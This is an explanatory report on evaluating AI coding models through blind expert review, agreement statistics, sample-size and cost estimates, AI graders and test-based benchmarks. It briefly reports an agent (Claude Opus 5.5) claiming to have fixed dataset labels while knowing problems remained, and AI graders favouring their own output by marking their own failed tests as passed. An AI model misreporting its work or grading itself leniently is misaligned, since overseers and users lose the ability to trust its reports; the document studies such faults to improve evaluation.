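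Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one answer dominates. For *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), raters judged whether patches from two repair tools fixed the underlying cause of a security bug. They agreed on 81% of one tool's patches and 86% of the other's, yet the kappas were only 0.57 and 0.62. The paper attributes this to the sample, in which most patches were real fixes, making chance agreement high. That's a fair defence of the raters, but a sample with few bad patches also gives little evidence that they can spot one. It helps to report agreement on acceptances and rejections separately. In the 100-patch example, when one engineer accepts a patch, the other also accepts it 73% of the time, and the figure for rejections is 67%.

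### When almost everything fails

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found unusually high agreement when it tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Three people compared each piece of work with a professional's version, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, which the paper presents as high reliability.

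However, the best of the six agents produced passing work on only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), and two who rejected every project without reading it would always agree.

The judges still seem to have agreed more often than chance would predict, because individual judges passed more work than the majority did. If 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of judges, about 8.4% of the votes were split two to one. Combined with the agents' average pass rate of 1.75%, this implies that individual judges passed between 3.4% and 4.6% of the work, and that kappa was between 0.14 and 0.36. Kappa could have been a little higher, since Mazeika and colleagues also audited the work that judges had passed, which may have lowered the published pass rates.

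The judges also compared agents with one another, choosing a winner or a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.36. This raw agreement is much lower than the previous figure, but agreement beyond chance is at least as high. The judges chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

Raw agreement becomes more informative as the agents improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects. Judges who passed projects at random at that rate would agree only 73% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, but if it fell to 85%, kappa would be 0.44, higher than before.

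### How far engineers agree about code

Engineers agree well when the question is narrow and the patches are small. For *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three developers compared 100 pairs of patches without knowing which models had written them. Both patches in each pair fixed the same bug and passed the tests. The developers agreed 92.3% of the time on which patch preserved more of the original code, and 84% on which was easier to review. The task made agreement easier because the functions were about ten lines long and the smallest possible fix usually changed one or two tokens, so unnecessary rewrites were easy to see. For *PAFT* (2026), three annotators chose the more reasonable of two anonymous bug fixes, judging correctness and unnecessary changes, with similar results.

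Agreement is much lower on readability. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers judged Java code written by a language model, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.14. Experience made little difference, with an alpha of 0.04 among beginners and 0.16 among advanced developers. The majority called most of the snippets readable, which probably explains part of why alpha was so low.

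| Study | Question | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Models Edit Too Much* | Which patch preserves more of the original? | 92% | 0.85 |
| *When Models Edit Too Much* | Which patch is easier to review? | 84% | 0.69 |
| *PAFT* | Which patch is more reasonable? | Not given | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* | Does the patch fix the underlying cause? | 81% and 86% | 0.57 and 0.62 |
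| *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* | Which patch is better? | 68% | 0.54 |
| *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models* | Is the code readable? | Not given | 0.14 |

Reviewers seem to agree more when they share a background. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports moderate to good agreement among Java developers with similar backgrounds. Their agreement, measured with a statistic other than kappa, was 0.81 on whether code was well structured, 0.67 on naming and 0.53 on whether it used familiar patterns. According to the paper, such agreement may exist only within one company or a group of like-minded developers. That limit is acceptable when a company is choosing a model for its own team, but not for a public ranking.

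The best data on maintainability come from Schnappinger and colleagues, who collected about 2,000 ratings of Java files from 70 professional developers. According to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024), the developers disagreed substantially on 17% of the files. Less experienced reviewers may agree less. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023), agreement about which classes (units of code) were problematic ranged from 45% to 70%, depending on the reviewer.

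Experts can disagree even about whether a particular criticism is right. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Any two of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments.

Reviewers disagree in working projects too. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) studied patches that had received conflicting scores in OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source projects. In one Qt review, the reviewers argued for five days about whether the patch covered enough and never agreed, a disagreement that careless reading can't explain.

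### Mistakes and differences of taste

The clearest evidence that experts' tastes differ comes from *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 73 experts rated 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity, readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

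Two experts' ratings of the same pair of programs differed by 1.74 points on average. People choosing among the six scores at random would differ by 1.94. The average gap was 1.93 for commenting, practically the same as random choice, and 1.49 for readability. The comparison is rough, because the gap expected by chance depends on how often the experts used each score. In one example, both programs generated Fibonacci numbers, but the second had far more comments. One expert rated the pair 5 and the other two rated it 1.

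Mokhova and colleagues report no agreement coefficient because they don't think these questions have right answers. The experts understood what they were comparing, since each had first passed a test on telling such programs apart. But they spent only about 40 seconds on each pair, so haste may explain some of their disagreement.

Reviewers' mistakes affect a ranking differently from their taste. A tired engineer who misreads a patch could mark down any of the models. Over many reviews, such mistakes narrow the gaps between the models' results without favouring any model, and collecting more reviews makes up for the lost precision.

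When reviewers differ in taste, the ranking depends on who they are, however many reviews they do. Suppose Model A writes terse code and Model B explains every step. Four of the shop's six engineers like terse code and choose A in 70% of comparisons, while the other two choose A in 30%. Model A wins 57% overall. If only two of the six had liked terse code, Model B would have won 57%. Reviewing a thousand more patches would give a more precise estimate of each panel's preference, but the two panels would still disagree.

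This may not be a problem for the shop, because the six engineers will have to maintain the code and their taste is part of what the shop wants to know. A ranking published for everyone needs many reviewers from different teams.

Differences in reviewers' strictness are easier to deal with. METR's maintainers rated about 85% of the human reference patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable but accepted only 68%, which means many rejections depended on how strict the maintainer was. The shop's balanced allocation already spreads a strict engineer's rejections across all the models.

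Reviewers who often disagree about single items can still produce similar overall rankings. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators scored the output of machine translation systems. For English to Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared, because most of their disagreements cancelled out. For English to German, the correlation was higher on single documents (0.40) but lower overall (0.69), as one would expect if those translators had more lasting differences of taste. They also shared fewer documents, which could explain some of the difference.

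The shop can check why its engineers disagree by giving each of them a few of the same patches again some weeks later, under new numbers. Engineers who contradict their own earlier verdicts are making mistakes or facing very close calls, while those who repeat their verdicts but contradict their colleagues have different standards.

### How votes become scores

Acceptance rates can go straight into a ranking. Pairwise votes need another step, because each vote compares only two models. Most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that

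P(A beats B) = e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB)

The expected split of votes between two models depends only on the difference between their strengths. If the strengths are equal, each model should win half the votes. If model A wins 60%, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

Suppose reviewers compare each pair of three models, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 69 times. That gives A 129 wins, B 100 and C 71. A computer can start with equal strengths, which predict 100 wins for each model, then raise A's strength and lower C's until the predicted totals match the real ones. The matching strengths are about 0.81 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C, and they also make the observed votes most probable.

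Arenas usually multiply these numbers by about 174 and add a constant. The multiplier is chosen so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With C fixed at 1,000, B scores 1,070 and A scores 1,141.

The model can rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with common opponents. But it assumes that a single number describes each system. Suppose each pair is compared 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 60 times each. All three systems then have 100 wins and get the same score, even though reviewers prefer one system in every pair. This could happen if reviewers notice correctness in one pairing and style in another. Publishing the results for each pair along with the scores would reveal the cycle.

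### How many comparisons does it take?

Suppose Model A's true win rate against Model B is 60%. The shop wants a test with only a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equal models and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting A's advantage.

When the true win rate is near one half, the standard error of the observed rate is 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. To count as significant, the observed rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For an 80% chance of getting that far, the true rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. If *d* is the distance between the true win rate and one half, then *d* = 2.8 × 0.5/√*n*, and

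*n* = 1.96 / *d*²

(The 1.96 here is 1.4 squared. It matches the earlier 1.96 by coincidence.)

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 49 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many reviews. A small team can therefore detect a large difference between two models but is very unlikely to detect a small one.

A buyer doesn't always need this much evidence. If the two models cost the same and the buyer has to choose one, it can take whichever wins more comparisons. With 49 comparisons, it would choose the better model about 92% of the time if the true win rate is 60%. At 55%, that falls to about 76%, but a wrong choice would also matter less. The larger numbers of comparisons are for someone who wants to publish a claim or needs a good reason to pay more.

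The formula also assumes that reviewers always recognise the better patch. If they pick the wrong one 20% of the time, Model A wins 80% of the comparisons in which its patch is better and 20% of those in which it is worse. Its true win rate of 60% then appears as 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the shop needs 544 comparisons instead of 196. An error rate of 20% is realistic, since two reviewers who each made that many mistakes would agree 68% of the time, and the professionals who graded GDPval agreed 71% of the time. The 84% agreement on ease of review in *When Models Edit Too Much* would correspond to an error rate of about 9%. These conversions treat every disagreement as a mistake, although some will be differences of taste.

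Ties also raise the number of comparisons needed. If reviewers call 30% of comparisons a tie, the shop needs 280 comparisons to get 196 with a winner.

### More tasks or more reviewers?

Four reviews of one task are worth less than one review of each of four tasks. If one patch is plainly better, most of the four reviewers will choose it, and the later votes mostly repeat what the shop already knows. With *m* judgements per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of

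1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With four judgements per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 196 comparisons become about 372, spread over 93 tasks. A correlation of that size is plausible. If Model A's patch is truly better on 60% of tasks and reviewers make mistakes 20% of the time, the correlation is 0.35.

A task can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent comparisons, however many people judge it. When ρ is 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, so the shop's 30 tasks can't be worth more than 100 comparisons in total.

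Riley and colleagues simulated many small studies by drawing from their nearly 140,000 translation ratings. They compared one rating per item with two ratings per item on half as many documents. For each design, they calculated the stable ranking probability, which is the chance that all the significant differences in one study point the same way in a repeat. One rating per item gave more stable rankings, and they recommend it for a fixed budget. They caution that other kinds of work may have different patterns of disagreement.

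A ranking of coding models needs only the average preference across tasks, so adding tasks is better than adding reviews per task. More ratings per item are needed to test how closely a model's answers match the spread of human opinion on each item, for example on how offensive a comment is, because one or two ratings are too few to measure that spread. For tests of that kind, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could be the best use of a fixed budget.

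By that logic, the shop lost some precision by having each patch reviewed twice. If two reviews of the same patch have a correlation of 0.3, its 60 reviews per model are worth about 46 independent ones. Reviewing 60 tasks once each would have given it the full 60. But the second reviews let it measure agreement and check whether guessing the author affected the verdicts. A larger study could keep most of the precision and most of the value of these checks by assigning a second reviewer to only a quarter of the patches.

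Adding tasks doesn't remove the need for several reviewers, because each person's habits affect all of their reviews. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters using social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. Detecting a difference between two simulated models on several measures took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored raters' habits, and 2,500 when it accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments. The effect may differ for code reviews, but an analyst who treats 35 reviews by one engineer as 35 independent opinions will still be overconfident.

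Riley and colleagues also strongly recommend that the same rater judge every system's output for a given document, because a rater may be unusually harsh on one document. The shop's rule against showing an engineer the same task twice therefore leaves more noise in the comparison. METR's maintainers did see tasks again. METR found that this made no difference, but its estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from a six-point fall to a nine-point rise in acceptance with each successive wave of reviews. If the shop had more tasks, it could try both designs and see which gives the steadier result.

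### What METR's sample could detect

METR's maintainers reviewed about 60 test-passing patches from each of Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two of these models have acceptance rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60), or about 9 points. The observed rates must therefore differ by about 18 points to be significantly different. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference would have to be about 26 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 30 patches for maintainers to review, so the significance threshold for comparisons with it rises to 22 points.

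So the study could not have ranked three similar models, and most of the order among Anthropic's models is uncertain. The result for GPT-5 is somewhat stronger. METR's published averages imply that maintainers accepted about 27% of GPT-5's test-passing patches and about 42% of those from the four Anthropic models together, a difference of 15 points with a margin of error of about 13. The same difference between GPT-5 and a single Anthropic model with 60 patches would not have been statistically significant.

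These calculations treat all the patches as independent, but the models worked on the same issues. Comparing them issue by issue could be more precise, because a difficult issue or a fussy maintainer would affect both models. However, only four maintainers reviewed the patches, and calculations based on patches alone can't show how much the result would have changed with four different maintainers.

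### How to report the ranking

The shop should publish an interval for each difference between models, because the intervals for two separate rates can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Suppose two models get 100 reviews each, with acceptance rates of 62% and 48%. Their 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 52% to 72% and 38% to 58%. The difference is 14 points with a margin of error of just under 14, so it is barely significant.

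The bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate such intervals. The analyst draws 30 tasks at random from the shop's 30, allowing repeats, keeps all the reviews of each task drawn, and recalculates the differences between the models. After a few thousand rounds, which take little computing time, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The analyst draws whole tasks because drawing single reviews would treat two verdicts on the same patch as independent. The analyst can also redraw the engineers to estimate how far the result depends on the panel, though with six people this is only a rough guide. Zhuo and colleagues used 100 rounds for their arena's intervals, which leaves only two or three results beyond each end.

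A report should list tied votes separately from wins and losses so that readers can calculate the win rate with or without them. In the vulnerability study, raters preferred patches from a tool called Kumushi 68 times and patches from OpenAI's Codex 39 times, and called 37 comparisons equal. Kumushi's win rate is 64% if ties are left out and 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and both figures are legitimate. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% interval around the 64% runs from about 54% to 73%.

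A tie in the ranking can mean either that the models are equally good or that the study was too small. The shop can decide in advance that a difference of less than ten points wouldn't affect its choice. If the whole interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10, the shop can call the models equivalent. If the interval extends beyond that range and includes zero, the comparison is unresolved.

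Comparing more models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two apparent differences on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs.

For the shop, suppose the engineers accept Model A's patches in 34 of 60 reviews, Model B's in 31 and Model C's in 18. With a correlation of 0.3 between two reviews of the same patch, the results are:

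| Comparison | Difference in acceptance | 95% interval | Interval corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 27 points | 7 to 46 | 3 to 50 |
| B and C | 22 points | 2 to 41 | −2 to 46 |
| A and B | 5 points | −15 to 25 | −20 to 30 |

The shop can say that its engineers accept more of Model A's work than Model C's. It can't yet tell whether B's acceptance rate differs from either of theirs, so a ranking that reflects this uncertainty would list A as first or second, B as anywhere from first to third, and C as second or third.

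## What does expert review cost, and can AI graders replace it?

If one model's patches are better in 60% of comparisons, it takes about 196 comparisons to show it. An engineer has to read two patches for each comparison, and that reading time is most of the cost.

### A budget from measured times

Recorded review times depend heavily on the work. The experts hired by Mokhova and colleagues spent about 40 seconds on a pair of short programs, while the professionals who graded GDPval took more than an hour per comparison. For larger pieces of code, the most useful record is from Zhou and colleagues, whose experts averaged 68 minutes per case. Their instructions allowed 15 to 20 minutes to understand the AI agent that the code was meant to evaluate, then 20 to 30 minutes for each of the two solutions. Small bug fixes would take less time. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review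 took, but it published neither the times nor the hourly rate it paid.

An hour per comparison is therefore a reasonable allowance when the patches are large or the reviewer has to explore the codebase. If reviewers charge $150 an hour, 196 comparisons cost $29,400, before recruitment and the cost of running the models. Other goals need more or fewer comparisons:

| Goal | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
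| Choose the better of two models 92% of the time, if its true win rate is 60% | 49 | $7,350 |
| Detect a true win rate of 60% | 196 | $29,400 |
| Detect the same advantage when reviewers pick the worse patch 20% of the time | 544 | $81,600 |
| Detect a true win rate of 55% | 784 | $117,600 |

The $150 hourly rate is an assumption, and the totals are proportional to it. If each comparison takes 68 minutes, the $29,400 becomes about $33,300. Zhou and colleagues also gave each expert two hours of training, which would add $1,800 for six reviewers. Comparing three models means testing three pairs, so detecting a 60% win rate in each pair would cost $88,200.

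The online shop pays less because its engineers read one patch at a time and accept or reject it. If each of its 210 reviews takes half an hour, the trial takes 105 hours, or 17.5 hours for each of the six engineers, and costs $15,750 at the same rate.

### Costs that money doesn't remove

Few people know any given codebase well enough to judge a change to it. Even METR had only four reviewers for its three projects. Reviewers are harder to find for a private codebase, because nobody outside the company has seen it. An outside expert can learn it, but the company has to pay for that time, and the expert still judges the code without having to maintain it.

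The people who know the code already have too much to review. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026). Half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that answer. The respondents were also giving opinions, not measurements. But LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) had already called manual review the bottleneck in April. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system. That is more worrying for anyone planning a blind review, because hired reviewers will usually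 have even less context than colleagues.

Expert review also takes time. Six engineers who can each spare four hours a week need about eight weeks for 196 one-hour comparisons. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top models on Artificial Analysis's general index. By 13 November, its successor, Fable 5.2, was passing 52% of attempts on a new benchmark from the data company Surge AI, compared with 32% for Fable 5.1 (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026, *sudo L7*). A team that had started reviewing Fable 5.1's patches in September would have finished after it had stopped wanting to use that model. It could reuse the tasks to compare only the new model with its current choice, but its engineers would already know the tasks.

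### How an AI grader works

An AI grader is available at any hour, and a team can rerun it on every new model. Simple graders read a patch and score it. Newer ones are agents that can open files and run commands, much like the models they grade.

For the shop's export bug, the grader would get the ticket, a copy of the repository with the patch applied, and a rubric. One criterion might require that an order without a phone number exports with an empty cell, and another that unrelated errors still stop the export. The grader could create a damaged order with no customer record, run the export, and see that the program writes a row when it should have stopped. It would fail the patch on the second criterion and cite the output as evidence. Writing the rubric also takes expert time, but the team writes it once per task and can reuse it for any number of patches.

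### What sudo L7 tests

Heiner and colleagues use this kind of grader. Senior engineers wrote sudo L7's 60 tasks, 38 of them in private codebases from three companies. Each task started from a place where a leading model had failed. The team then tested several agents on each task to check that it wasn't hard for only one of them.

The requests are deliberately vague, like "Make this faster". In one task, a user of a charity app asks for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, with 267 passing tests, but the app already had that feature, and the agent had come across its code. Under the rubric, an agent gets credit for pointing out the existing feature and asking what the user needs.

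The tasks have 1,287 criteria in total, with a median of 22 per task. The most serious criteria number 374, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of those for its task. More than half of them concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked its work, warned the user about a risk or reported honestly what it had done. In one task, Opus 5.5 repaired more of a faulty dataset than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but failed because it reported that it had fixed the labels when it knew that problems remained, whereas Sonnet reported what it couldn't fix. A maintainer who saw only the two patches might well have preferred Opus's.

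The grader is GPT-6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex. It reads the full record of the agent's session, inspects and runs the code, and for some tasks can open the application in a browser. It also gets the task author's notes on what to look for. For 44 tasks it gets the output of automated checks, which it treats as evidence and not as the score. It marks each criterion as a pass, a partial pass or a fail, but isn't told which criteria are serious enough to fail the attempt.

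Nineteen models attempted every task three times, in their developers' own harnesses where possible. These six did best:

| Model | Developer | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 31.1% |

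The other 13 passed between 9.4% and 18.9%, including Gemini 4 Argon at 16.1% and Grok 4.7 at 12.2%. For a model near 50%, Heiner and colleagues estimate a margin of error between 7 and 13 points, depending on how consistent its attempts at each task are. The order of the top three is therefore unsettled, but their lead over the bottom 13 is much too large to be luck. With the wider margins, 78 of the 171 pairs of models differ significantly.

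The grading isn't blind, because a session record usually shows whether the agent was running in Claude Code or Codex. OpenAI also makes both the grader and two of the ranked models. Heiner and colleagues note that favouritism towards OpenAI can't explain why three Claude models came top. It could have made their lead look smaller than it is.

### Do the graders agree with engineers?

Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate graders with software engineers on tasks from a wider pool. For five of those tasks, a second engineer also judged the attempts, which shows how far two people agree:

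| Agreement with the first engineer | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On single criteria (293 verdicts) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| On the better of two attempts (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

On individual criteria, each of the three AI graders agreed with the first engineer about as often as the second engineer did. This is the best evidence so far that current models can apply an expert's rubric to code. But agreement was probably higher than it would be in a fully blind test, because both engineers saw the graders' verdict before giving their own whenever the three graders were unanimous. This could have drawn the engineers towards the graders and towards each other.

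GPT-6 Sol, which graded the leaderboard, isn't one of the three. Heiner and colleagues say it matched the best graders at a much lower price in an internal comparison that included the engineers' labels, but they give no agreement figures for it.

### Calibrating a grader against people

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how to align a grader with human judges. The researchers rebuilt 129 tasks from real sessions with coding agents and scored the finished work from 0 to 2 on each of 11 qualities, such as robustness, readability and whether the program runs.

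The researchers first had two developers score the same pieces of work independently, and used their disagreements to reword the scale until the two agreed more closely. A third developer then read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the work and set a reference score. The researchers then gave the rubric to the AI grader. Its scores didn't match the reference scores well enough, so they kept the reference scores fixed and rewrote the grader's instructions over several rounds, specifying what evidence to look for and where one grade ends and the next begins.

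After this tuning, the grader agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether work was at least partly usable, and the two developers averaged 92.9%. But that measure treats scores of 1 and 2 as the same. On the full scale, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.144 between the grader and the developers, compared with 0.341 between the two developers.

The grader did much better on some qualities than on others. It agreed with the developers on the choice of architecture about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.32). On whether the program ran properly, its agreement with the developers was 0.28, compared with 0.62 among the developers themselves, even though it had evidence from running the program. The developers agreed with each other on readability no more than chance would predict, so the grader had no common standard to learn.

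These figures cover 56 pieces of work, which seem to be the same ones used to tune the grader. If so, agreement on new work could be lower. Shi and colleagues conclude that their grader can only partially replace people, and the chance-corrected figures suggest that it should take over only a small share of the grading.

### Known faults

When an AI grader compares two solutions, its choice can depend on which comes first. Mokhova and colleagues showed models the same pairs of programs in both orders. GPT-5 mini chose the same program both times in 63% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Random choices would match half the time, so Claude's result means that it often chose by position. The programs differed only in matters of taste, such as the number of comments, so a grader may be more consistent when one patch has a bug. The usual remedy is to ask again with the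 order reversed and count contradictory answers as a tie.

AI graders may also favour longer answers. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders against choices that programmers had made while using AI tools. In chats about code, the graders preferred longer explanations, while the programmers preferred shorter ones. The graders also gave too little weight to clarity when judging short completions inside a file.

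The best grader matched the programmers' choices only 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the kind of work, even when verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were excluded. This is weaker evidence against the grader than it seems, because people also disagreed with the programmers. When Mittal and colleagues asked other people to judge 30 examples of each kind of work, the majority matched the original programmer only 67% to 83% of the time. Some of the programmers' choices also came from *Copilot Arena*, where the median vote took seven seconds.

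A third fault is that graders can favor their own work, which matters most when the grader's developer has a model in the comparison. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether objective criteria would remove this bias. Twelve models judged whether each program passed each of its unit tests, whose results were already known. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few models showed no such bias.

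GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its huge ratio comes from rare mistakes. Some of those mistakes may not be favouritism, though they still raise its own score. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades the program.

On a separate test of following instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than with a rubric. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. They also link the bias to a model's ability to recognise its own output, so deleting the author's name from a patch may not help.

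Most of the graders in these three studies date from 2025, and newer ones may perform better. A team can check its own grader cheaply by swapping the order of the patches. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes another check, attaching a long note that justifies one solution without changing its code. If the verdict changes, the note influenced the grader.

### Why good agreement can still produce the wrong ranking

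An AI grader can agree with engineers on 90% of verdicts for each of two models and still reverse the engineers' ranking. Suppose engineers check 100 criteria for each model and find that Model A meets 70 and Model B meets 66. If the grader wrongly fails Model A on ten criteria, wrongly passes Model B on ten, and agrees with the engineers on the rest, it will score A at 60 and B at 76.

An AI grader can rank models in the wrong order when its mistakes depend on which model it is grading, for example if it scores long explanations higher and only one model writes them. With 86% agreement, the gap between two models could in principle be wrong by as much as 28 points, 14 for each model. Real graders are unlikely to be that biased, but an agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

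Under a strict pass rule, small error rates on single criteria can add up to a large one for the whole attempt. Each task in sudo L7 has about six criteria that an attempt must meet to pass. If a grader judged each criterion correctly 86% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, an attempt that met all six would pass only 40% of the time (0.86⁶). This estimate is too pessimistic, because mistakes tend to cluster and some disagreements between the grader and the engineer are the engineer's mistakes.

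GPT-6 Astra's results may be an example. It agreed with the first engineer on 86% of individual criteria but preferred the same attempt in only 9 of 15 pairs, where a coin toss would agree in about seven or eight. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement on preferences could be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

By contrast, the AI grader used by Zhou and colleagues picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but matched them on only 75% of the separate judgements behind those decisions. One of the two systems was clearly better most of the time, so the grader could be wrong about several details and still name the winner. It would have less room for error when comparing two closely matched models. In a separate check, repeated runs of the same grader gave the same result only 84% of the time.

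### Combining people and AI graders

METR's study divided the work between automated tests and maintainers. A team can similarly have an AI grader judge every patch and use human reviews of a random sample to correct the grader's results.

Suppose the shop has 400 patches from each of two models, and the grader accepts 60% of Model A's and 52% of Model B's. Engineers then review 100 randomly chosen patches from each model without seeing the grader's verdicts. Among Model A's, they reject 17 that the grader accepted and accept 3 that it rejected, so the grader's acceptance rate was 14 points too high. Among Model B's, they reject 10 that it accepted and accept 7 that it rejected, so its rate was 3 points too high. Subtracting these errors gives acceptance rates of 46% for Model A and 49% for Model B, which eliminates Model A's 8-point lead.

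The corrected difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 200 human reviews alone would have given a margin of about 14 points, so the 800 automated verdicts added very little precision. This is because the grader disagreed with the engineers on nearly a fifth of the patches. If they had disagreed on only 5%, the margin would have been about nine points, and the engineers would have needed 500 reviews to match it without the grader. Avoiding those 300 extra reviews, at half an hour each and $150 an hour, would have saved $22,500.

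The shop can also run graders from several companies and have engineers review every patch on which the graders disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that disagreement tends to flag the criteria most affected by self-preference. But graders can all make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident comment, so engineers also need to review a random sample of the patches on which the graders agreed.

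The shop has to treat disputed patches separately from the rest when it calculates the result. For disputed patches, it uses the engineers' verdicts. For the rest, it corrects the graders' verdicts using the error rate in the random sample. Calculating one error rate from all the human reviews would make the graders look less accurate than they are, because the disputed patches are probably the hardest to judge.

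Before the shop trusts the grader, the sample has to show that the grader is about equally generous to every model. A grader can agree with the engineers on most patches and still favor one model. Detecting that takes many reviews: if the grader and the engineers disagree on 15% of patches, the shop needs about 235 reviews per model for an 80% chance of noticing a ten-point difference in generosity. Two engineers should also review some of the patches independently, to show how much of the disagreement is normal between people.

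The shop also needs fresh human reviews for each new model, because the grader may treat that model's style differently. The number needed depends on the gap between the grader's scores for the new and current models. If the new model scores 30 points lower, reviewing 40 patches from each will usually be enough to confirm that it is worse, but a five-point gap again requires hundreds of reviews.

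## How does blind review differ from automated benchmarks?

An AI grader's mistakes may change with each new model's style, so someone has to keep checking its judgments against those of engineers. Designers of automated benchmarks try to avoid this by deciding in advance what a good patch must do, so that a computer can apply the same standard to every model. This is far cheaper than blind review, but a fault in the standard affects every score until someone finds it.

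### How tests grade a patch

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind METR's study, has 500 tasks based on GitHub issues that developers have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and that its patch must then pass two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and passes if the patch fixes the problem. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

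SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, applies the same method to longer tasks. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Tests can pass a bad patch or fail a good one. Bad patches pass when the tests cover too little. The shop's catch-all patch would pass both sets of tests, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many real patches that had passed.

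Good patches fail when the tests require something the model wasn't asked to do. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the developer who originally fixed the issue happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before its behaviour is tested. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the model is told about only one.

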